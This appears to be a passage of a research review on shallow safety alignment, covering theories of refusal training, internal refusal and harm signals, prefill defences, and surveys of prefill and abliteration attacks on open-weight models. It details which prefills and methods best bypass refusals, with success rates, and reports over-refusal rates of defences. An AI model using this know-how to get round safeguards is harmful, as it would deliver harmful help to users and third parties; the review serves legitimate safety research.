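For replies whose harm isn't settled so neatly, Young uses harm information, the average squared change in expected harm at a position. Suppose a model complies at the first token with probability 0.8, and 10% of complying replies switch to refusal at token 20. A refusal has a harm of 0 and a completed answer a harm of 1. Expected harm is 0 after a refusing first token and 0.9 after a complying one. If the model complied at first, expected harm either rises to 1 or drops to 0 at token 20. The harm information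 is 0.13 at the first token, 0.072 at token 20 and zero everywhere else, so the model can learn from both positions early in training.

Once training has cut compliance at the first token to 1%, the harm information at token 20 falls by a factor of 80, to 0.0009. Switching to a refusal at token 20 would make just as much difference to any reply that got that far, but few replies now do. This puts Qi and colleagues' argument about rewards in mathematical form and shows that the signal fades gradually as refusal improves.

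Young's analysis also avoids the problem that synonyms cause for Lyu and colleagues. Two wordings that lead to equally harmless replies have the same expected harm, so the choice between them adds nothing to the gradient, however unpredictable the choice is.

Young concludes that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the optimisation works. That is too strong unless the early tokens determine whether a reply is harmful. In Qi and colleagues' prefill test, 43% of Llama 2's replies did not count as harmful even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Early in training, a model that still wrote such openings itself would get some training signal from the tokens that followed.

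The main proofs also assume that each position has its own parameters. In a real model all positions share them, so an update from the first token also changes predictions at the hundredth. Young allows for this in an appendix and concludes that these incidental changes don't affect harm. But the proof assumes that harm is already determined at those positions, in replies the model itself would write. It doesn't cover an opening supplied by a user, after which the outcome may still be undecided and a general tendency to refuse, learnt at the first token, might carry over.

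Young ran no experiments but proposes one that would measure how far the aligned model diverges from its base model at late positions in harmful text, and how likely it is to start refusing there. The simpler theory predicts almost no divergence. The version with shared parameters predicts some divergence, but no higher probability of refusal than in the base model. A higher probability would count against both theories.

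Young also derives a remedy that penalises the model during training whenever it fails to start a refusal after a harmful opening. In the idealised solution, a penalty of weight β adds β to the log-odds of refusing at that point. With β = 5, a 1% chance of refusing becomes 60%, but a chance of one in a million becomes only 0.015%. If the base model would almost never refuse after such an opening, training needs a much heavier penalty and must move the model much further from the base.

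### Signal decay and base-favoured tokens

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) attributes shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens along the sequence, and gives two reasons for the weakening. First, a late token depends on more preceding text, which dilutes its gradient as it passes back through the model's attention to that text. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

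Both reasons have problems. These models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, so the loss at a late token passes back through the same number of layers as the loss at an early one. No parameters belong only to the early positions. Such decay should also hamper pretraining, yet base models predict late tokens better than early ones. Bach and colleagues define a gradient magnitude for each position, but their evidence consists of output probabilities and attack results.

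Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, though during training that removes refusal rather than instilling it. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than later. The loss was also much higher there, since an aligned model assigns low probability to a compliant opening. Because the first tokens were both early and improbable, the result fits decay along the sequence and Lyu and colleagues' account equally well.

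Bach and colleagues' main measurement is a count of base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. They compared ordinary instructions with harmful requests that had an opening designed to get past refusal. At the first three positions, the count was 45 for the harmful requests and 30 for the ordinary instructions. From about position 15 on, the counts were 35 and 25. They interpret the early counts as competition between old and new preferences, and the late counts as incomplete learning during training.

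The counts alone can't support that distinction. Probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the trained model does. Suppose a base model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training could change these drastically, to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, or only slightly, to 0.403, 0.299, 0.199 and 0.099. In both cases, the base model favours three of the four tokens.

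Other details make the counts of base-favoured tokens a doubtful sign of unfinished learning. The counts are highest at the start of the reply, where training changed the model most. The most common base-favoured tokens were an end marker, line breaks and punctuation, which have more to do with style than with safety. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the aligned model Llama 3, so part of the difference may come from comparing two releases. A version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) with a longer appendix reports that base-favoured tokens became more frequent after the training designed to complete the learning. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues take this as confirmation that their penalty works as intended, but if the counts measured incomplete learning, they should have fallen.

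Bach and colleagues' test of a change to decoding is more informative. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its replies, they lowered the score of each token the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models' scores for it. With four tokens of an opening supplied, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method amplifies the differences that training made between the models, so it would have no effect if they were identical after the opening. Some tendency to refuse therefore seems to remain after the opening, which is hard to reconcile with Young's claim that late changes have no bearing on harm.

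Four tokens is still early in a reply, though. The change also raised the divergence from the base model from 0.5–1.8 to 6–10, which is large enough to disrupt the text in other ways. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly stayed within about two points, but many are multiple choice and would not reveal garbled replies.

### Where the predictions differ

In Lyu and colleagues' account, the training signal for a token depends on how unexpected the token is. In Young's, it depends on how much the token changes the expected harm, and in Bach and colleagues', it depends on the token's position in the reply. The table shows how strong a signal each account implies for four kinds of token, assuming that training includes those tokens.

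| Token | Lyu and colleagues | Young | Bach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a refusal where the base model would comply | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| One of several harmless wordings late in a refusal | Moderate | None | Weak |
| Start of a refusal after 50 tokens of harmful text | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Predictable stock phrase at the start of every reply | Weak | None | Strong |

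In ordinary safety training, the early tokens are mostly the same as the unexpected tokens and those that determine whether a response is harmful. An early peak in divergence therefore fits all three theories.

Less common training methods distinguish between the theories better, and the results so far count against decay by position. Lyu and colleagues used the usual supervised loss to train models on refusals placed after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The success rate of prefill attacks dropped sharply, so the signal at that depth was evidently strong enough to learn from. Ma and colleagues' training moved the peak in divergence to the point where the model states its decision. Kumar and colleagues' staged DPO affected tokens beyond the first few, which would be surprising if the DPO objective itself prevented changes at later positions.

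Choosing between the surprise and expected-harm theories is harder, partly because they apply to different training methods and developers usually combine several. Supervised fine-tuning rewards exact wording, so it should change style late in a reply even where safety isn't at stake. Reinforcement learning that rewards only safety should change late wording just as a side effect. Bach and colleagues found a divergence of about 0.5 towards the twentieth token of Llama 3.1's replies, which could reflect style, a remaining tendency to refuse, or both. They did not report the probability of starting a refusal at those positions, which Young's proposed test also requires.

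Lyu and colleagues also tested their account by inserting harmful text in the middle of refusals, but this shows how a trained model continues a reply, not how training shaped the model. A direct test would record each token's gradient during a base model's safety training, then compare early and late tokens that were equally predictable to the model. If gradients decay along the sequence, the late tokens should still have smaller ones, whereas Lyu and colleagues' account predicts little difference.

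## Studies of the internal signals behind refusal

The experiments so far measured the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns to tokens. They show that a model often stops refusing once a user has supplied a few words of its reply, but not whether information about the harm is gone by then or is still present without affecting what the model writes. Researchers can examine this in open-weight models because they can read and change the numbers a model computes to produce each token.

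### Reading a signal and changing it

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) and passes the list through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Researchers call the list at a given layer the token's hidden state, or activation. Each layer can draw on all earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a request can carry information about the whole request.

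A simple way to look for a harmfulness signal is to average the hidden states for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, v. If v has length 1, the strength of the signal in a hidden state h is the projection h·v. For example, if each state had only two numbers, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) would give a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a small classifier that learns how much weight to give each number in the hidden state.

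A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests establishes a correlation. The model itself may make no use of the information. To test that, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes. Adding 1.5v in the example raises the projection to 3.5, and if v matters for refusal, the model should then refuse more often. This is called steering. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. With m(x) for the probability that the model complies with request x, and h′ for the copied state, the effect is:

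m(x, with h replaced by h′) − m(x)

Intervention experiments can also be misleading. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, gave small aligned models a short affirmative prefill, then replaced the hidden state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful requests. This restored refusal in 100% of cases. But the average state from harmless requests had the same effect at every layer, so the effect was not specific to harm. Any large disruption stopped the models from continuing the prefill, and they defaulted to refusing.

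### From a single direction to a distributed signal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's hidden states mediates refusal. According to Kwon's account, adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests as well. The finding gave researchers a simple way to turn refusal up or down, and many later defences and attacks build on it.

Other work soon suggested that refusal is more complicated. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but with different activation patterns.

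Kwon looked for a single direction in the model's hidden state that could predict the decision to refuse. Given a deliberately weak prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The best single direction predicted the outcome with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a probe using the whole hidden state scored about 0.85. In another small model, SmolLM2, one direction did as well as the full probe. The Qwen result suggests that the decision is spread over several directions in at least some models, although the sample is small and predicting which refusals persist despite a prefill is a narrower task than the one Arditi and colleagues studied. Switching off any one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, left refusal unchanged.

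In Kwon's experiment, harmfulness and refusal were also different signals. The direction that separated refused from answered requests was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated harmful from harmless requests, so the model could represent a request as harmful without being about to refuse it.

In ordinary use, refusal depends on harm as well as on alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of harmful requests, whether or not they contained such words. It also refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous and 8% of ordinary harmless ones, though these came from different datasets. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, conclude from causal interventions that models often reject harmful requests without deep reasoning about why they are harmful. The two findings are compatible because a model can classify requests accurately without working through the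 reasons.

### What fades during a prefill

A prefill can't change the hidden states of the request itself, because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Any information about harm in those states therefore remains. Kwon found that a short prefill cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%, but the harmful requests it now answered still had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. This leaves open what happens to the signals at the tokens of the reply, which the model uses to predict what comes next.

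Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, followed harmfulness and refusal separately through the prefill and into the text the model wrote afterwards. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at an intermediate layer would on average affect the final layer, and so relates hidden states to words in the vocabulary. From lists of refusal words and harm-related words, they derived directions for each signal. They then expressed each reading relative to harmless conversations:

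z = (c − μ) / σ

Here c measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of c for harmless conversations. A score of 0 therefore means that c equals that average.

The refusal and harmfulness signals both weakened as the prefill grew, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to its harmless level, while the harmfulness signal stayed above its own and remained detectable in the text that followed. Yang, Zhao and Li call this refusal-state erosion. As the model wrote, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

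These are correlations, and a signal at a supplied token partly reflects the token itself. Kwon measured a harm signal at the start of replies to harmful requests. It averaged 2.80 with no prefill, 0.22 with an affirmative prefill, and −0.82 with an innocuous opening that made no offer to help. Some of the erosion may therefore occur because the supplied words don't look like a refusal. The harmfulness signal could likewise stay high partly because a long prefill itself contains harmful text.

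*J-Anchor* also includes an intervention that records the refusal and harmfulness scores just before the prefill, at the token that names the assistant's role. If these exceed a threshold, it multiplies the higher of each direction's refusal score and the harmfulness score by a factor ρ to set a target for that refusal direction. It then adds whatever is needed to the hidden states to reach the target. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the success rate of a short prefill on StrongREJECT from 65.2% to 1.0%. The same procedure along random directions reduced it only to 49.5%, so the direction matters. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, random directions worked almost as well as the refusal directions, with success rates of 0.3% and 0.0% respectively, so that result is little evidence about refusal in particular.

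The procedure raises the refusal score above its level before the prefill. For most of the models ρ was 3, so if the refusal score was 2 before the prefill and the harmfulness score was 1.5, the target would be 6, three times the original refusal score. The experiment shows that a strong push along the refusal directions brings refusal back, but not whether returning the signal to its original level would be enough.

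### Does the harm signal fade as well?

In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about harmfulness. They trained a linear probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones, using the final layer's hidden state at the end of the request. The probe was over 98% accurate at that position, but its accuracy fell to around 50%, or chance level, after a short affirmative prefill. They call this semantic representation decay and argue that the style of the prefill overwrites the signal of malicious intent.

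The information may still be there despite the drop in accuracy, because the probe learned its cut-off at a different position. Suppose harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones 0, with a cut-off of 2. If the prefill lowers every score by 5, they become −1 and −5. The probe now labels everything harmless and is right half the time, but a cut-off of −3 would separate the two groups perfectly. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the states in two dimensions, where the groups merged, but such a plot can hide differences along the thousands of dimensions it leaves out.

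Zhou and colleagues' own defence uses a second probe, trained on hidden states from after prefills and partial harmful replies, to recover the intent of the original request, so it depends on some of that information surviving. *J-Anchor* similarly calibrates its readings separately for tokens in the reply. It uses layers 40% to 85% of the way through the model, whereas Zhou and colleagues use the final layer, which is closest to the choice of the next word.

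The measurements are therefore compatible. The harm signal becomes hard to read in its original form, at least in Llama 2's final layer, but a method adjusted to the reply can still detect it in newer models. The evidence does not fully support the claim that the prefill overwrites the intent. Training a new probe at each position and layer of the same model, with identical prefills on harmful and harmless requests, would show how much information is lost.

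### How the supplied words keep their hold

Kwon also tested where in the reply a signal has to change for refusal to return, and found that the important region was early but longer than one token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the harm direction to the prefill and the first seven or so generated tokens brought refusal back in 42% of cases, about as often as adding it to the whole stretch of reply under study. Adding it to the second half at double strength restored refusal in 6% of cases, and adding it only at the first generated token restored it in 9%.

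Kwon got better results from a fuller intervention, which added a vector to the model's hidden states in the early part of each new reply. The vector was the average difference between the hidden states when the model refused normally and when it complied after a prefill. On requests not used to compute the vector, adding it restored refusal in 74% of cases, while adding a random vector of the same length restored it in none. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 12% to 18%.

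To find out how the prefill keeps influencing the reply, Kwon blocked the early generated tokens from attending directly to it. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, but was 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other text. The result from the base model, which has had no safety training, is more informative. Blocking its attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model behaved similarly.

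The prefill's influence therefore seems to come mostly from language models' ordinary tendency to continue the text they are given, and doesn't require a special mechanism that suppresses refusal. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a refusal opening makes even a base model continue refusing. Safety training still affects what happens when the prefill's influence weakens, since the aligned model tends to return to refusing and the base model has no such tendency. However, most of Kwon's interventions were on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the return to refusal did not replicate cleanly in the 7-billion-parameter aligned model.

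### The marker that opens the assistant's turn

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether safety decisions depend too heavily on the "template region", the chat template's tokens between the user's message and the reply. They compared harmful and harmless requests of equal length in six aligned models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

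With harmful requests, attention at the end of the input shifted from the request to the template region. This is a correlation, so the researchers also copied hidden states from harmless requests into runs with harmful ones. The models were more likely to start complying when the copied states came from the template region than when they came from the request. Some of this difference is expected, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last template token, and almost any decision about that word would show most strongly in the states near that token.

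*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same marker can bring out a safety judgement later in a reply. The researchers cut off replies in harmful and harmless conversations at many points and inserted the marker again. A linear probe on the hidden state at the inserted marker distinguished the two kinds of conversation with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes on the reply's last token were consistently less accurate, and the two kinds became harder to separate there as the reply grew longer.

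This helps explain the disagreement about fading signals. The harm signal may be weak at an ordinary word in the middle of a reply, but the model can process the evidence again at a marker where it has been trained to select a response. That evidence includes the harmful reply as well as the request, so high accuracy at the marker doesn't mean that the original signal from the request has persisted.

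Inserting the marker also changes behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues let the model continue from the marker, it often refused, even after hundreds of tokens of harmful text. This fits the theory of shallow alignment well, because the marker recreates the start of a reply, where safety training made refusal likely. But since inserting the marker intervenes on the text, the result does not show that the model would have begun to refuse without it.

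### Reasoning models at the first token

Refusal can also fail without a prefill. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared each of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which write out their reasoning before answering, with an ordinary aligned model from the same family. They located 200 attention heads associated with refusal in the ordinary model, used the heads' effects to derive a refusal direction at each layer, and averaged the projection onto these directions over all layers.

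While the models read a harmful request, the signal in the reasoning models partly followed the signal in the ordinary models. At the first generated token, it dropped sharply in the reasoning models but stayed high in the ordinary ones. Yang, Yu and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse". The gap widened in all three pairs of models, though much less in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

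The models' different first words may explain part of the gap. The reasoning models nearly always opened with a word of agreement such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse, while the ordinary models tended to open with an apology. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the signal also dropped on harmless requests. A drop at the first token is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the model will comply.

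The interventions are better evidence that the opening matters. Yang, Yu and colleagues either made the models begin with a short phrase about safety or added the refusal direction only at the first generated token. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT without a jailbreak.

| Change at the first token | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One safety-related word | 20.1% | 4.5% |
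| Eight-token safety phrase | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal direction added | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One word did slightly better than the longer phrase, and a change to the hidden state had a similar effect without adding visible text. The comparison doesn't include a neutral word or a random direction as controls, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from displacing the usual opening. It does show that a small change at the first token affects reasoning that may run for hundreds of tokens.

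### How well the defences work

Each of these findings led to an inference-time defence. For reasoning models, Yang, Yu and colleagues trained SafeToken, an artificial token placed at the end of the prompt. Training adjusts only the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers that represent the token and leaves the rest of the model fixed. SafeToken cut the StrongREJECT success rate from 37.3% to 2.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 4.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model. A token trained the same way but placed at the front of the prompt gave no protection.

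SafeToken also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The token was weaker against jailbreaks that rewrite the request. With GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a prompt, the success rate on the 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 62.0% to 25.3%. Yang, Yu and colleagues suggest that such attacks interfere with the model's ability to recognise harm, which a token aimed at refusal would not correct.

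*Any-Depth Alignment* comes in two versions, both of which check the reply at regular intervals. One inserts the marker, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and stops the main reply if a refusal appears there. The other only applies a probe to the hidden state at the marker and stops the reply if the probe flags harm. When the reply already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer to an AdvBench request, Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the time without a defence, 90.8% with the separate branch and 100% with the probe.

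Zhang and colleagues report an over-refusal rate on XSTest of 0.4% with the probe, compared with 14.0% for the undefended model. The probe can only stop replies, so it can't make the model answer requests it already refused. The 0.4% must therefore include only the probe's own false alarms, and the user would still see the model's usual refusals in addition.

Yang, Zhao and Li retested both versions alongside J-Anchor. All three defenses resisted prefills much better than the undefended models. After 500 harmful tokens, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT with J-Anchor was at most 0.3% on three models and 11.5% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 90% or more without it. The probe did better on Qwen3-8B, at 0%, but worse on Gemma 4, at 8.9%.

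The paper's main argument for J-Anchor is that it refuses fewer harmless requests, but that result depends on which model judges the responses. The table shows over-refusal on XSTest as judged by WildGuard, a trained classifier, and DeepSeek-Flash, a general language model.

| Model | Judge | No defence | J-Anchor | Any-Depth Alignment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 7.6% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
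| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Flash | 6.8% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | WildGuard | 12.0% | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | DeepSeek-Flash | 9.2% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | WildGuard | 6.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek-Flash | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 4.0% | 5.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-Flash | 2.8% | 5.2% | 3.2% |

J-Anchor does better than the probe on every model when WildGuard is the judge, but worse on every model when DeepSeek-Flash is, possibly because the two judges treat answers cut short by the probe differently. The evidence supports J-Anchor as an effective defence against prefills, but it doesn't show which of the two methods inconveniences ordinary users less.

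### Why these defences do not bind a local user

J-Anchor, Any-Depth Alignment and SafeToken are additions to the model's normal operation, so a local user can run the model without them, as with the filters described earlier. A host can keep them on even for customers who are allowed to write the start of a reply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit on local use and recommend their method for servers and closed services where the operator controls the software.

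When the model runs on a server, the protection can extend to attacks other than prefill. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues' probe lowered the average success rate of four attacks that alter the request from over 50% to 2%. After 1,000 steps of further training on ordinary instructions, the defended model still refused more than 99% of the time with 100 tokens of a harmful reply prefilled, which matters to a host that lets customers fine-tune.

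A user with local access can use the same tools to strengthen or weaken a refusal signal, and abliteration makes the weakening permanent in the weights. Even if the user leaves the weights and hidden states alone, a harm signal that only a separate probe acts on offers no protection against their prefill. The signal can affect the output on that user's machine only if the model itself has been trained to return to refusing when the signal is present. Zhou and colleagues attempt this by using their intent probe to set rewards during training, so that the resulting behaviour is part of the released parameters.

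## Surveys of released models given a prefilled reply

Developers train refusal in different ways, so results from two or three models can't show how reliably released models in general still refuse once a user writes the start of the reply. Research on this began in December 2023 with *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023), in which prefills raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 0% to 66% as judged by an automated system, and to 91% as judged by a human reader.

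In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security research group, published the broadest survey since then. It covers 50 models from six developers, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

### How the FAR.AI study worked

The main test used 115 prefills (23 families of five variants) for each of the 179 ClearHarm requests, with 115 ordinary attempts per request as a baseline. Each family used a different method to lead a model towards an answer. Another language model wrote most of the prefills, and none of the families imitated the way a particular model usually responds.

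Two judge models then scored the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much each reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5. The researchers divided this rating by 5, so their threshold of 0.8 means a rating of 4 or 5. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled each reply as harmful or not. Both judges saw the request and the text the model had generated, but not the prefill, so the supplied words couldn't raise the score. The main results count a reply as harmful only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated it 4 or 5 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful.

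The study reports two rates for each model:

- The best-family rate is the share of requests for which at least one of five variants worked, using whichever family did best on that model.
- The any-attempt rate is the share for which at least one of all 115 prefills worked.

For the baseline, the researchers divided the 115 ordinary replies into 23 groups of five. They used the best group for the first rate and all 115 replies for the second.

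### Results for recent models

Among the large recent models except Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-family rate ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS with its reasoning stage bypassed, and the version of Qwen3-Next without a reasoning stage. The rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking was about 32%. With all 115 prefills available, nearly every model came close to 100%, and Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 75%.

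Without a prefill, the models varied widely in how often they refused, with Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refusing most consistently. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help at least once in 115 attempts on 83% of requests, so a prefill could raise that rate by at most 17 percentage points. The effect is easier to see with five attempts, where a prefill raised the rate from 54% to 96%.

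The baseline also depended on the requests. On StrongREJECT, which covers a wider range of subjects than ClearHarm, DeepSeek-R1's any-attempt rate was only 22% without a prefill. With prefills it was 90%, compared with 99% on ClearHarm. The rate differed much more between the two sets of requests without prefills than with them.

Averaged over six representative models, the three most successful families of prefill worked on 67% to 74% of requests. A generic statement of willingness to help worked on 20%, and a version that referred to the request worked on 47%. Some families did well on one model and badly on another. An evaluator who tries only one stock prefill may therefore find a low success rate on a model that other prefills would easily defeat.

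### Model size and the comparison with base models

Struppek and colleagues found no general benefit from size. Within most families, small and large models had similar any-attempt rates, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones did worse. But most of these rates are close to 100%, so differences between sizes would be hard to see. The best-family rate leaves more room for differences to show, and the study's appendix gives it for the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 at three sizes, as a percentage of ClearHarm requests.

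| Llama 3.1 model | Best five, no prefill | Any of 115, no prefill | Best family, prefill | Any of 115, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 42.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 98.3 |
| 8B, aligned | 67.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| 70B, base | 47.5 | 90.5 | 89.4 | 98.3 |
| 70B, aligned | 36.3 | 81.0 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| 405B, base | 53.6 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 98.3 |
| 405B, aligned | 23.5 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 97.2 |

Larger models were better at refusing plain requests. The best-of-five rate fell from 67.0% for the smallest aligned model to 23.5% for the largest. With a prefill, the three sizes were within about two points of each other, so the largest model's advantage almost disappeared.

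The table also compares aligned models with their base models when both receive an opening, which Qi and colleagues' prefill test did not do. At every size, the aligned model's best-family rate was slightly higher than the base model's, which is roughly what shallow alignment predicts.

Aligned models may still have some tendency to refuse despite these figures. The judges required replies to give strong practical help, and training to follow instructions makes a model better at writing such replies. That probably explains why the aligned 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than its base model even with no prefill. A large aligned model may lose some successes because it returns to refusing and gain others because its answers are clearer, and the two effects could cancel out in the figures.

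### Harmful text in the reasoning stage

Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning in their main test of models with a reasoning stage. When an attack on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded, the harmful material typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. The researchers counted these replies as successes. In the samples they read, the harmful parts were usually well organised, for example as numbered steps or working code.

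That is the right way to count for a local user, who can read everything the model generates. On a service that hides the reasoning, the customer would see the same reply as a refusal. A developer that scores only final answers could therefore report a much lower rate for the same model, even if its measurements were correct.

With a prefill in the reasoning stage, GPT-OSS mostly wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. The 120-billion-parameter model gave harmful help on 25% of requests in 115 attempts, and the 20-billion-parameter model on 26%. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning stage and prefilled the final answer, the rate was at least 99% for both sizes.

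Part of that increase came from the loss of the reasoning itself. With no prefill, bypassing the reasoning stage raised the larger model's any-attempt rate from 0.6% to 29.6%. The same change lowered DeepSeek-R1's rate from 83% to 14%. The reasoning stage evidently supports refusal in the larger model but is where harmful text mainly appears in DeepSeek-R1, so the presence of a reasoning stage does not show whether a model is safe. Its effect depends largely on how the developer trained it, and some developers now train models to correct a harmful line of reasoning.

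Nor could the researchers always remove the reasoning stage. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next largely ignored the attempt and reasoned anyway.

The researchers also wrote a prefill for each of two more resistant models, after studying how each model responded to borderline requests outside the test set. They report that this took little effort. The prefill for GPT-OSS-120B worked on 92% of requests. The one for Qwen3-Next Thinking worked on 55%, compared with 32% for the best general family of prefills. That rose to 84% when the researchers also cut the model's reasoning short. A model's resistance to a fixed set of general prefills is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a prefill written by someone who has studied it.

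### The quality of the answers

A prefill would be less of a concern if it also made the model much less capable. To test whether it does, the researchers used prefills on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. When its reasoning stage was bypassed, almost every family of prefill lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, the average loss was about 15 points.

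Most of the loss of accuracy seems to have come from skipping the reasoning stage. Qwen3-Next, which kept its reasoning stage, lost little or no accuracy on the mathematics problems with most families. An attacker can largely avoid the loss on GPT-OSS by using the tailored prefill, which lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The tailored prefill also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general families.

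The researchers also compared prefills with abliteration. They ran abliterated versions of three models five times per request, with no prefill. The table gives the share of requests that received harmful help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also compared the abliterated models' answers with answers obtained with a general prefill, based on clarity, completeness and depth. The table gives the share of these paired comparisons in which it chose the answer obtained with the prefill.

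| Model | Success rate of abliterated model | Prefilled answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 7.8% |

Struppek and colleagues note that the abliterated models' success rates roughly match those of an attacker who uses all the prefills, but that attacker had 115 attempts and the abliterated models had five. With five attempts each, abliteration succeeds much more often on Qwen3-Next Thinking (78% against 32%) and somewhat more often on GPT-OSS-120B (98% against about 91%).

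The comparison of quality has a similar imbalance, which favours prefill. For each request, the researchers selected the reply with the highest helpfulness score, preferring longer ones, and the prefilled model had many more replies to choose from. The result for Qwen3-Next is robust because the abliterated models won despite this disadvantage, but selection may partly explain the preference for prefilled answers from GPT-OSS. With the tailored prefill, Qwen3-Next Thinking's share rose from 7.8% to 28.5%.

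*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found abliteration much more effective than prefill on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including some with added safeguards. It probably overstates the gap, because it used a generic prefill, and generic openings also did poorly in the FAR.AI survey. Still, both studies found that abliteration is the stronger attack on some models.

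### How much weight the figures can bear

The any-attempt rate applies to someone who can try 115 openings and recognise the one good reply. It is a useful upper estimate of what the tested prefills can achieve, but it overstates what a casual user would get. The best-family rate is closer to what an ordinary persistent user could expect. If five tries succeed on 74% of requests, the formula for repeated attempts implies that a single try works at least 24% of the time on average. For 90%, the figure is at least 37%. These averages are higher if some requests are harder than others. Even one attempt with a good prefill would therefore succeed fairly often.

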